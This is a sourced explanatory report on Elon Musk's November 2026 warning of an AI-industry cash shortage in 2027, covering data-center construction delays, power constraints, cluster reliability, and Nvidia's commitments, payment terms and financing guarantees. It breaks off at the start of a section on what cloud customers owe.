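# Elon Musk's warning of an AI industry cash shortage in 2027

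## What Musk said, and when

On Saturday, November 21, 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, warned that the artificial intelligence industry would face a severe shortage of cash in 2027. In a short post on X, the social network he owns, he addressed the industry's spending on data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train AI models and run them for customers. Companies pay for this equipment up front and earn money from it only once it is running. Musk argued that a delay of even a few months would require hundreds of billions of extra dollars.

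Musk was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software library. Chollet had argued that AI shares were a bargain because demand for computing power still exceeded supply. Musk wrote about building and money and did not address demand.

### The post

*Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (Faisal, 2026) reproduced Musk's four-sentence post. Musk first wrote that getting so much computing equipment "turned on, cooled and working reliably is incredibly hard." He then predicted, "The cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year." He explained that even "cumulative industry delays of a few months" between paying for the equipment and earning from it "will mean hundreds of billions of incremental dollars just for working capital," and ended by asking, "Where will that come from?"

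Those sentences contain three claims. Musk claimed that bringing this much equipment online is very hard, and that delays of a few months would force the industry to find hundreds of billions of dollars more. His question also implied that there is no obvious source for the money. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reader can accept one and still doubt the next. Data centers may open late without hurting their owners much if the owners also pay their suppliers late. Even if the industry needs as much extra money as Musk wrote, there may be no shortage if lenders are happy to provide it.

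"Incremental" means money beyond what companies already planned to raise, so the record sums they have raised so far don't show whether they will run short. "Cumulative" is less clear. It could mean that small delays in power, cooling and testing add up to a few months at a typical site, or that Musk was adding up the delays of all the companies. The typical-site reading seems likelier, since the delays of a whole industry would total many years.

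Musk was also more definite than much of the coverage. He wrote that the delays "will mean" the extra billions, while *Elon Musk warns AI industry's cash shortage is "going to be nuts"* (Mark, 2026), a post on a bearish investors' blog, used "could." Musk gave no odds on the delays, though he plainly expected the shortage.

Musk showed no calculation, named no company, and did not say how much spending he had in mind. He gave the length of the delay only as "a few months." Faisal cites Goldman Sachs data that put the industry's investment in AI close to $1 trillion in 2026, so a few months of it could plausibly come to hundreds of billions. The post also did not mention that SpaceX borrows heavily to buy AI chips, which gives Musk a close view of the problem and a stake in how lenders judge his competitors.

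Reports date Musk's post to either November 21 or November 22 because of time zones. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk warns AI boom may face ‘hundreds of billions’* (2026) went online at 7:59 on Sunday morning in India, which was 9:29 on Saturday evening in New York, so the post was up by then. Bloomberg's November 22 story dated the post to November 21, according to 김 (2026), in *머스크 “내년 AI 업계, 심각한 현금 부족 위기 닥칠 것” 경고*, a report on the Korean news site Insight. 东方财富网's *马斯克最新警告：AI行业明年或面临数千亿美元的资金短缺* (2026), which carries a story from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, gives the date as November 22, since it was already Sunday in China.

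Coverage also muddled Musk's exchange with Chollet. According to 김, Bloomberg described the post that Musk answered only as one calling chipmakers' shares cheap relative to their profits, which fits Chollet's argument. Faisal credits Musk with the claim that running AI models for customers earns margins of 70% to 85%, but 东方财富网 quotes that figure from Chollet, and it does not appear in Musk's four sentences. Faisal also has Musk agreeing that demand is strong. Musk did not say that, although his worry about switching on "this amount" of equipment suggests he presumably thinks there is demand for it.

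### The terms

Musk used "compute" to mean the chips, servers, networks, power and cooling that companies use to train and run AI models. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. A company's free cash flow is the cash its operations bring in minus its capex. When free cash flow turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. This now happens even to very rich companies. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion in October 2026, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (2026).

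Musk used "working capital" loosely, to mean the cash a company needs between paying for compute and earning from it. In accounting, the term means roughly cash, inventory and customers' unpaid bills, minus what the company must pay within a year. It excludes chips that will run for several years. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) also defined the term loosely in *马斯克警告：AI明年或现严重资金短缺* (2026), as the cash that keeps a business running from day to day.

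The lag is the time between paying for compute and earning revenue from it. Late equipment costs its owner cash because the owner has already paid for it and must keep paying interest, rent and staff, while the customers whose payments were meant to cover those bills have not started paying.

Suppose a company borrows to buy servers and expects customers to pay from April, but the cooling system keeps failing its tests until July. The servers cost the same, but the company loses three months of planned income and still owes interest each month. Payment for the next batch of chips may fall due in May, and the company has to find that money elsewhere even if demand is strong. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) made the same point in *算力疯狂扩产埋隐患？* (2026), writing that slow construction, installation or testing can open a large cash gap while demand stays strong.

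That makes Musk's shortage, on its face, a liquidity problem, in which a company has a sound business but lacks cash now. A solvency problem is worse, because the company owes more than its business will ever be worth and a bridging loan can't help. The two can look alike from outside for quite a while, since in both cases the company is asking for money and the revenue hasn't arrived.

A data center delay hurts a company more if it has little other income. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large cloud data centers and usually have other business that can support a late site for a few months. Osmonbekov counts Meta among them, and Oracle calls itself one. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly buy AI chips and rent them out, and they borrow heavily to do so. If a neocloud's chips sit in a building without power, it has little other income to repay its lenders. Musk's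 post is about the industry as a whole and doesn't separate the two groups. That is one reason "hundreds of billions" is hard to interpret, because a sum that would only inconvenience some of these companies would put others out of business.

### The market that week

Musk was writing at the end of a very bad week for AI shares. On Friday, November 20, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, closed down 3.70%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.93%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 5.28%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Dow were now in a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent high. Lichtenberg's report for Fortune, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026), counted seven straight losing sessions for the S&P 500, its longest run since February 2020. The Associated Press's *U.S. stocks tumble, and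 the S&P 500 drops* (2026) put the index 10% below its October record. Sinkewicz's report for Fox Business, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction* (2026), said the sell-off had erased the Nasdaq's gains for the year.

Chipmakers fell the most. Nvidia, whose processors fill most AI data centers, fell 14.01% on Friday and was down more than 40% from its October 6 peak, Xinhua reported. Advanced Micro Devices, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%. CoreWeave fell 12.02%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had gone public that week, and its shares lost much of their first-day gain on the second day of trading.

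The selling was as heavy in Asia. Japan's and South Korea's main indexes each fell about 5% on Friday, according to Lichtenberg. Taiwan, whose economy relies heavily on semiconductors, did worse, with its Taiex index closing down 6.23%. At its low that day, the index was more than 28% below its October 6 high, as Faisal reported in *Taiwan Bans Short-Selling Below the Previous Close After Its Worst Market Week* (2026). Faisal called it the worst week in 35 years, but according to LSEG data cited by Lichtenberg, it was the worst since October 1997.

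Taiwan's regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, responded by restricting short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, so in a falling market short sales add to the pressure. The commission tightened its rules three times in November:

- From November 9 it cut the daily cap on sell orders backed by borrowed shares. The cap had been 30% of a share's average daily trading volume and became 3%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Tightens Short-Selling Rules After Sharp Market Decline* (2026).
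- On November 19 it added a curb on shares that had already fallen by 3.5% or more.
- On November 21, the day of Musk's post, it announced that from Monday nobody could sell short below the previous day's closing price. It also raised the deposit that short sellers must put up from 130% to 150%.

The last of these, a ban on short selling below the previous day's close, was the broadest. In *대만, 증시 폭락에 비상⋯"전일 종가 미만 공매도 금지"*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, 김 (2026) lists an exemption for brokers who are hedging and an appeal to institutions to stop lending out their shares. Faisal reports that Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of the island's national news agency, called the ban the first blanket restriction of its kind since 2015.

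Musk's post did not cause the selling, because he posted on Saturday, after the markets had closed. But two of the worries behind the selling were the same as, or similar to, worries in his post. Reuters, as cited by Lichtenberg, pointed to slower data-center expansion, higher borrowing costs and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned on November 12. Xinhua added reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. Borrowing was expensive. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, companies generally pay more than that, and investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again in December.

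With chip shares this far down, Chollet saw a chance to buy. Musk's reply doesn't quite contradict him, because a cheap company can still run out of cash. Its shareholders may do badly if it has to sell new shares at a low price to get through the year.

### How people took it

Most outlets repeated the post with little comment. Zhitong Finance (智通财经), a Chinese financial news service, was one of the few to explain who is hurt when a data center is delayed. According to its article *马斯克再发警告：AI公司明年将面临“疯狂现金短缺”* (2026), AI companies cannot grow as fast as their investors want, and data center operators earn nothing on the billions they have invested.

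观察者网 described the disagreement between Musk and Chollet well. Chollet was betting on demand and profit margins, while Musk was worried about the time between spending and earning. But it presented the two as separate commentators on the same market and never mentioned that one was replying to the other. It also dated Chollet's post to November 22 local time, which would put the reply before the original post.

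The bears took the post as confirmation. Mark stressed that the warning came from someone who builds AI data centers himself. He also argued, as Musk had not, that companies unable to finance a delay would postpone their projects further, which would push revenue further away and increase the need for cash again. That spiral is possible and would make a timing problem much harder to fix, but it depends on lenders refusing to cover the initial gap, and Mark offers little evidence that they would. Mark separately questions whether the builders will find paying customers at all, which is a different concern from Musk's.

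Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, read the post to mean that AI cannot continue without immense outside funding. This goes beyond what Musk wrote. Musk described only a builder that needs a loan to cover four late months, not one that needs new money every year because its customers never pay enough. Marcus's reading better fits companies whose free cash flow is already negative. They rely on outside money for part of the construction even when everything opens on time, and a delay increases that dependence.

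Lenders and analysts had been making similar complaints for weeks before Musk posted. On October 15, Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, for the news site Semafor, that people who lend to AI projects were growing more fearful and exasperated. Eight days later Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told CNBC that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure because governments were borrowing so much at the same time, a remark quoted by Osmonbekov. A large borrower could still raise money, however. Apollo later helped arrange about $44 billion of debt for SpaceX, which Reuters reported the day before Musk's post. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted by Lichtenberg, saw the high yield that SpaceX had to offer as a sign that weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave would soon be unable to raise any capital.

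Others in finance were calmer, though they were discussing share prices, not Musk's warning. Chris Larkin of the brokerage E*Trade attributed Friday's fall to sentiment and pointed out that only five of the last 15 corrections had become bear markets, which are longer and deeper declines. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank called growth and earnings strong. Neither remark is strong evidence against a cash shortage, because a company can report healthy earnings while it is short of cash.

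Oracle has publicly defended its financing, and CoreWeave had already responded to Musk's October warning about neoclouds. A CoreWeave spokesperson told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish "speculative capacity" from businesses with creditworthy customers, contracted revenue and a record of delivering. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody will want the compute, but a weaker one to the November 21 post, because contracted revenue brings in no cash until the equipment works.

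## Why new computing capacity comes online late

Musk's argument starts with the difficulty of bringing computing capacity online. A delay hurts more when it comes late in a project. A developer still waiting for a permit has usually spent little, while one that has its chips but not a finished cooling system has spent most of the budget. Many of the alarming figures about late data centers count projects that have no permits or power yet, so they support Musk's argument less than they seem to.

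### From land to first revenue

To build a large AI data center, a developer buys land, applies for permits and asks the local utility for power. Builders then put up the shell and install electrical equipment and cooling. The chips arrive in racks, which technicians connect to power, coolant and each other. After the operator tests the system, the customer runs trial jobs and usually starts paying only when it accepts the results.

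A developer can need more than four years between buying land and delivering a data center, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026). They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

Construction takes up only part of that time. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts it at 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, and suggests that heavy spending could cut this to a year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months. The research institute Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements, puts large American campuses at just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI follows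 each site until it reaches a gigawatt, and by then the owner may have been renting out the first buildings for some time.

The last stages can go fast. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI, Musk's AI company, had built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days and started training a model 19 days after the first rack arrived. But xAI used an existing factory and brought in mobile gas turbines, so it avoided much of the wait for construction and grid power.

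| Stage | Reported time | What can happen alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and local approval | 14 months from announcement to county approval at Cloudburst's site in Texas | Power application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | Often longer than construction; four to eight years if it needs a new transmission line | Construction, at the developer's risk |
| Construction, including cooling and electrical work | 12 to 24 months | Chip orders; chip installation in finished halls |
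| Chip installation and networking | 19 days from first rack to first training job at xAI's site, an unusually fast case | Construction of other halls |
| Testing and customer acceptance | Operators rarely publish it; probably weeks, and longer if faults turn up | Very little within the same hall |

*Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency, puts the time to build a transmission line in advanced economies at four to eight years. A developer can limit the effect of an early delay by doing other work in the meantime. Testing is harder to reschedule, because nobody can test a liquid-cooled rack without power and coolant, or a large network before most of its racks are in place. A late chiller therefore delays everything after it, and the chips may already be in the building by then.

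### Power

S&P Global (2026) calls grid infrastructure the primary bottleneck, especially the lack of available transmission. Goldman Sachs lists shortages of parts and labor as the most common causes of delay. Both can be right, because access to power largely determines where a developer can build and whether the project starts, while shortages of parts and electricians delay sites already under construction. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that labor and equipment shortages threaten even prominent projects backed by big technology companies.

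*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), an article on findings by the insurance broker Howden, reports that data centers' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. This popular comparison oversimplifies the power problem because data centers account for only about 5% of American electricity demand, according to a research institute's figure that Cailian Press reported in September. Growth of 19% on that base adds about 1% a year to national demand, which a grid growing by 2% could supply if the power were in the right places.

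The grid often can't supply enough power for new data centers. In Virginia, data centers already use more than 25% of the electricity. Goldman Sachs sees higher risks to reliability in the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest, where utilities may have to turn some data centers away. It expects only slight tightening in Texas and Georgia, which are adding many power plants. Grid operators in three regions approved $75 billion of new transmission this year, Cailian Press reports, but the lines take four years or more to build and won't be ready by 2027.

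Connection queues lengthen the wait and exaggerate demand. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, proposed American projects totaling about 600 GW are still looking for power, while 183 GW have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of Texan data center demand as phantom. Goldman Sachs points out that developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a study and requires proof that the developer controls the land, and speculative applications have slowed.

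A developer can build its own power plant instead. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers in the US and Europe planning on-site gas plants, often as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. But they then have to wait for equipment. Turbines can take several years to arrive, and Deloitte expects no gas plant to be available before the 2030s unless its developer has already contracted for the equipment. Business Report found that the transformers that raise a power plant's voltage for the grid take more than three years on average. Companies that ordered early therefore have an advantage that others can't easily overcome by spending more now.

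Local opposition to data centers is also growing. It blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, S&P Global reported, citing the monitoring group Data Center Watch. The group's figure for the first quarter of 2026 alone was about $130 billion, according to Cailian Press. A Gallup poll cited by Business Report found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area.

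Those totals probably overstate the effect on 2027, because blocking a proposal is much easier than stopping a half-built site. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers in four Indiana counties that had frozen new permits. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts. Opponents can still delay a well-funded project by months or years, as they did at an Oracle campus in New Mexico.

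### How much capacity 2027 will bring

Forecasts for 2027 differ by tens of gigawatts, partly because they cover different regions and count different things.

According to Faisal, S&P Global's Market Intelligence division projects that data centers will add a net 8 GW or so of power capacity in 2026 and 20 GW in 2027. The forecast covers data centers of every kind in the United States and Canada, and "net" means new capacity minus whatever closes. It probably comes from the S&P Global report of November 20 that Cailian Press describes, which lists the same obstacles as Faisal: power shortages, slow grid connections and local opposition.

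The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. That would raise their average demand from 55 GW to 108 GW, or by about 11 GW a year. The agency's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed from the 945 terawatt-hours in its 2025 report, even though it says the capacity of dedicated AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. Goldman Sachs expects American data centers alone to add 35 GW of average demand between 2025 and 2027. It's hard to believe both forecasts, and the agency's looks too low unless construction slows sharply after 2027.

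Musk's figure of about 15 GW comes from a post on August 29, 2026, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). He called it a "consensus estimate" of how much AI compute produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year, but did not say whose consensus it was. He also wrote that the problem was harder than finding power, because companies must also build transformers, wiring, chillers and networks.

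Three days later, Musk spoke to the G20 group of large economies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) quotes a bot's summary of the speech that Musk reposted. The summary describes a power shortfall of "at least" 15 GW, whereas the earlier figure was "about" 15 GW of compute that companies could not turn on. According to Cailian Press, Musk reasoned that chip production is growing by 40% to 50% a year while electricity supply outside China grows by 10% to 20%. He added that Google and Anthropic rent compute from SpaceX because it built its own power plants, which is a selling point for his own company.

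*马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, an article from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, gives the arithmetic behind the August post. It projects that chipmakers will produce AI processors needing 45 to 50 GW in 2027, while data centers able to run them will grow by 28 to 40 GW, with a central estimate of 33 GW. Using that central estimate and the middle of the production range, the shortfall is roughly 15 GW. The full ranges allow a shortfall of anywhere from 5 to 22 GW, so they don't support the figure of "at least 15". Nearly all of the gap is in North America, which would receive 33 to 35 GW of chips and have room for about 20 GW.

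Fifteen gigawatts is about four months of 2027's chip production, close to the "few months" of delay in Musk's November post. Some of that delay would exist in any year, since chips that leave the factory in late December can't be running by the end of the year.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) is far more optimistic. It forecasts 50 GW of new data center capacity worldwide in 2027 and says the shortage could move to chips.

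| Forecast | Region | What it counts | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | US and Canada | Net additions, all data centers | About 20 GW |
| Estimate cited by Musk | North America | New AI capacity with power | 17 to 23 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | US | Scheduled additions, all data centers | 36.3 GW |
| Estimate cited by Musk | World | New AI capacity with power | 28 to 40 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World | New capacity, all data centers | 50 GW |

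If 50 GW is right, Musk's shortfall mostly disappears, though some of that capacity will go to ordinary computing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues have good evidence for part of the 50 GW. They identify 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that are in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Most are more than half finished. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, expects only about 25 GW, but Ontiveros and colleagues say his estimate was a hunch.

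Goldman Sachs' figure of 36.3 GW is harder to interpret. The bank describes it as scheduled capacity and warns that only 50% to 60% of scheduled capacity will arrive on time. Yet its forecast of 95 GW of total American capacity by the end of 2027 appears to include all 36.3 GW. Either the 36.3 GW already allows for delays, or the forecast ignores them.

### How often sites are late

Before 2026, roughly a quarter of data centers were late. Goldman Sachs found that, historically, 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that 26% of the 110 projects on its own list due in 2025 ran late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed*.

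In February 2026 Sightline warned that up to half of that year's projects could be late, and that up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues call that misleading. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more capacity under construction in the United States than the 5 GW Sightline found for all companies combined. They argue that Sightline's list includes many speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026.

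That objection is strong, and it matters for Musk's argument because companies rarely buy chips before they have a building to put them in. But Knuhtsen and colleagues go too far when they treat their steady forecast as reassurance. Over six months, their estimate of capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for the hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for sites that developers rent out. They had already allowed for delays to the dates that developers announced. A borrower that promised its lender one of those dates still has a problem, even if SemiAnalysis predicted the delay accurately.

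Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reports an estimate by the analytics company SynMax, based on satellite images, that about 40% of construction sites may be running more than three months late. The companies deny this. Cailian Press cites a JPMorgan report that builders had not started on more than 60% of the projects due in 2027, and that another 7% were already late. A site that broke ground in September 2026 could open between September 2027 and March 2028 if it took 12 to 18 months. Many of those projects will therefore miss 2027. The 60% is a share of projects, not of capacity, though, and the largest campuses may be further along than the rest.

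### When the power is on and the cluster still doesn't work

A rack of AI chips can use up to 40 times as much power as a traditional rack in the same space, according to S&P Global. Air can't carry that much heat away, so builders pump liquid through metal plates on top of the chips. This adds hoses, pumps and couplings to every rack, and any coupling can leak. If the flow stops, the chips slow down or shut off to prevent damage.

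The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's suppliers needed months to fix overheating, leaks and faulty connections between chips in its GB200 racks, each of which holds 72 processors. Operators publish very little about how often racks leak once customers are using them, so it's hard to tell how much of this was early problems with a new product.

Failures in general are better documented. When a company trains a large model, it splits the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one bad chip or cable can stop the whole job. If each server fails *r* times a day, a job that needs *N* servers fails about *N* × *r* times a day, so larger jobs stop more often.

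Kokolis and colleagues measured this rate at Meta in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). One cluster, with eight chips in each server, had 6.5 failures per thousand days of server operation, or about one every five months for a single server. At that rate, a job on 2,048 servers, or 16,384 chips, would fail about once every 1.8 hours, and a job on 131,072 chips would fail about every 14 minutes. A second Meta cluster had only about a third as many failures per server, so the rate depends a lot on the hardware and how well the operator maintains it.

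Meta had a similar experience with a real job. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, the company reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Faulty processors caused 148 of the interruptions, faulty processor memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Meta still used more than 90% of the time productively. Its software regularly saved the job's progress and usually restarted it without much help from engineers.

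A cluster can therefore earn money despite ordinary failures, but a much higher failure rate can prevent this. If each failure wastes 15 minutes in lost work and restarting, a cluster that fails every three hours loses about 8% of its time. A new cluster might fail ten times as often because technicians haven't yet found the bad chips and loose cables. It would then fail about every 19 minutes and lose around 80% of its time. A customer who wants to train a large model would refuse to accept it, even though almost every chip works.

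When customers run smaller jobs, an operator can rent out its working racks while it repairs the rest. Answering users' questions with a finished model, for example, takes far fewer chips at a time. Meta's figures come from older chips than companies are installing now. Newer racks pack more processors together and use liquid cooling, which may make them less reliable at first, but operators have had two more years to learn how to recover from failures.

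### Late sites and punctual ones

The neocloud Nebius rents a campus in New Jersey from DataOne, a developer that had never built a data center in the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed its schedule from public statements and satellite images. In March 2025 DataOne promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and the cooling and electrical work took much longer than the shell, which went up remarkably fast. DataOne delivered the first 25 megawatts around October. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it reached 50 in January or February 2026, four or five months late. Even so, 10 or 11 months is very quick for a data center, and Nebius was left waiting because DataOne had promised an almost impossible schedule.

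Core Scientific was building a campus for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering space at its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025. It then enlarged the Denton project, ran into permit trouble, and had to redesign the infrastructure after changes to Nvidia's GB200. It later also blamed weather and construction for the delays. Its new target was 250 megawatts for CoreWeave by the end of 2025. Satellite images from October 29 still showed several buildings without chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the date. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that delays at an outside developer would hurt its fourth-quarter results.

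The delay to Cloudburst's project in San Marcos, Texas, costs far less. The company announced the project in February 2025, when it still lacked many approvals, and promised the first 50 megawatts by the third quarter of 2026. It later moved the date to the fourth quarter. By June 2026 it had broken ground but had not started on the building's shell, so the new date looked unrealistic too.

Amazon did much better in Indiana. In December 2024 it announced Project Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic built mostly around a new campus there. By the end of October 2025 the cluster was running with nearly half a million of Amazon's own chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count the campus among the large sites that companies finished on time, along with one in Georgia that the developer QTS built for Microsoft.

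Amazon and Microsoft have built data centers for many years and can order scarce equipment well in advance. The neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave were relying on developers with much less experience. Still, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected CoreWeave to reach its target of 1.7 GW of working power by the end of 2026, because most of its other sites were on schedule.

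## Who has paid by the time a delay occurs

When a data center building is finished late, the cloud company usually bears most of the cost, because it has to pay for the chips soon after they arrive. A contract can shift part of this cost to the chip maker, the developer or the customer.

### The order of payments

Terms vary by contract, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Who pays | Whom | When | On what condition |
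|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Memory makers and chip factories | Around delivery, after promising to buy months or years ahead | The supplier delivers |
| Server builder | Chip maker | One or two months after delivery | The chips have shipped |
| Cloud company | Server builder | Sometimes a deposit, the rest around delivery | The racks have shipped, or passed a test |
| Developer | Construction firms and equipment makers | Deposits with the order, then monthly | The work is done |
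| Cloud company | Developer | Monthly rent from handover | The building has power and cooling |
| AI developer | Cloud company | Monthly, sometimes after a prepayment | The compute works |

One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon installed its own chips on its own campus for Project Rainier, so it didn't have to pay a landlord or cover a chip designer's profit margin.

Server builders get little attention in this debate, although they handle a great deal of the money. They buy chips, assemble them into racks and sell the racks at a thin margin. Nvidia (2026) reported $27.0 billion of sales to companies based in Taiwan, where many of the largest server builders have their headquarters, for the quarter to July 26, 2026, up from $12.0 billion the previous quarter. Sales to American companies fell slightly over the same period, so more chips are probably passing through builders that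 must pay Nvidia before a cloud company pays them. If the data center isn't ready and the cloud company can refuse delivery, the builder has to finance the undelivered racks. If the sale is final at shipment, the cloud company owes the money even when the racks go straight into storage.

The developer also spends early. It pays deposits to reserve transformers and chillers, then pays construction firms as they work, mostly with borrowed money. Rent normally starts at handover, so a late developer owes interest while collecting no rent, and its tenant has no rent to pay yet. Nvidia is a tenant too. As of July, it had signed $45 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun, $20 billion of which it expects to pass on to other companies. The start dates of these leases largely depend on when the builders finish.

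### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, and the company's profit was $65.3 billion. Nvidia has also committed to very large purchases, so it could face a cash shortage despite that profit.

Nvidia put its supply and capacity commitments at $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, a report for the German site Hardwareluxx. A year earlier, Nvidia had $50.3 billion of supply-related commitments. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

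A purchase commitment is a promise to buy, so Nvidia hasn't paid most of this money yet. Of the $279 billion in July, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027 and most of the rest over the following two years. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places a firm order, though it may have to pay for the change. Nvidia's cost of sales in the October quarter was about $29 billion. At that pace, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production, so Nvidia either expects much more growth or is ordering very far ahead.

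Construction delays therefore threaten mostly Nvidia's future orders. Nvidia can still collect payment for the chips it has shipped, but a customer with racks in storage has less reason to buy more. Nvidia warned investors in the same July filing that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centers or capital.

### Sixty days to pay

Nvidia's customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from $40.7 billion in April. Selling on credit is normal, but the average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture investor. Tunguz and Hudson Labs, a financial research company, both attribute the increase to longer payment terms.

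If customers had kept paying at April's speed, higher sales would have raised the unpaid bills to about $48 billion. Slower payment accounts for the other $15 billion, money that customers could keep in the bank or avoid borrowing for a little longer. But customers may have paid unusually quickly in April. They took an average of 53 days to pay in October 2025, and only a week longer nine months later, in July.

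Sixty days to pay covers a short delay, but a cloud company whose building is three months late will have to pay for its chips before it can switch them on, unless Nvidia agrees to wait longer.

### What Nvidia guarantees

Nvidia's longer payment terms are a form of vendor financing, which is credit or deferred payment that a supplier gives its own customer. Nvidia also helps customers raise money from others by promising to pay if business goes badly.

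In one such arrangement, Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum share of a neocloud's capacity, which reassures banks enough to lend to the neocloud, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, explained in August (Fortune, 2026). The neocloud uses the loan to buy Nvidia's chips. If it finds a customer who pays more, it can sell them the capacity instead, and Nvidia may take a share of the rent. These commitments typically last six years and totaled $36 billion in July. Kress insisted, "We're not making loans." That is true of these deals, but giving a buyer 60 days to pay is effectively a short loan.

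Nvidia also guarantees some of its customers' rent and power payments. The most it could owe under its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported.

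Up to $105 billion of the total concerns a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a developer, is building for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Nvidia disclosed the main terms:

- The guarantee covers defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways.
- It takes effect in nine phases, each generally beginning when the lease on a finished building begins. Nvidia expects the first no earlier than February 2028.
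- It shrinks over each 20-year lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.
- In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

The guarantee protects SB Energy if OpenAI stops paying for a finished building. If SB Energy finishes late, Nvidia has no rent to guarantee yet. The promise to rent capacity from neoclouds presumably has the same limit, since a neocloud can't rent out chips that don't work. Both arrangements make borrowing for construction easier, but neither covers a company's bills during a delay.

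Nvidia's investments are more useful for that, because they give a company cash at once. By July it held $99 billion of equity in AI developers, neoclouds and other companies, and had promised another $25 billion. In August it signed preliminary agreements with large investors, who might provide more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Those investors would decide on each loan themselves, and Nvidia might cover part of the loss if the equipment turned out to be worth less than expected.

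### What the cloud company's customer owes

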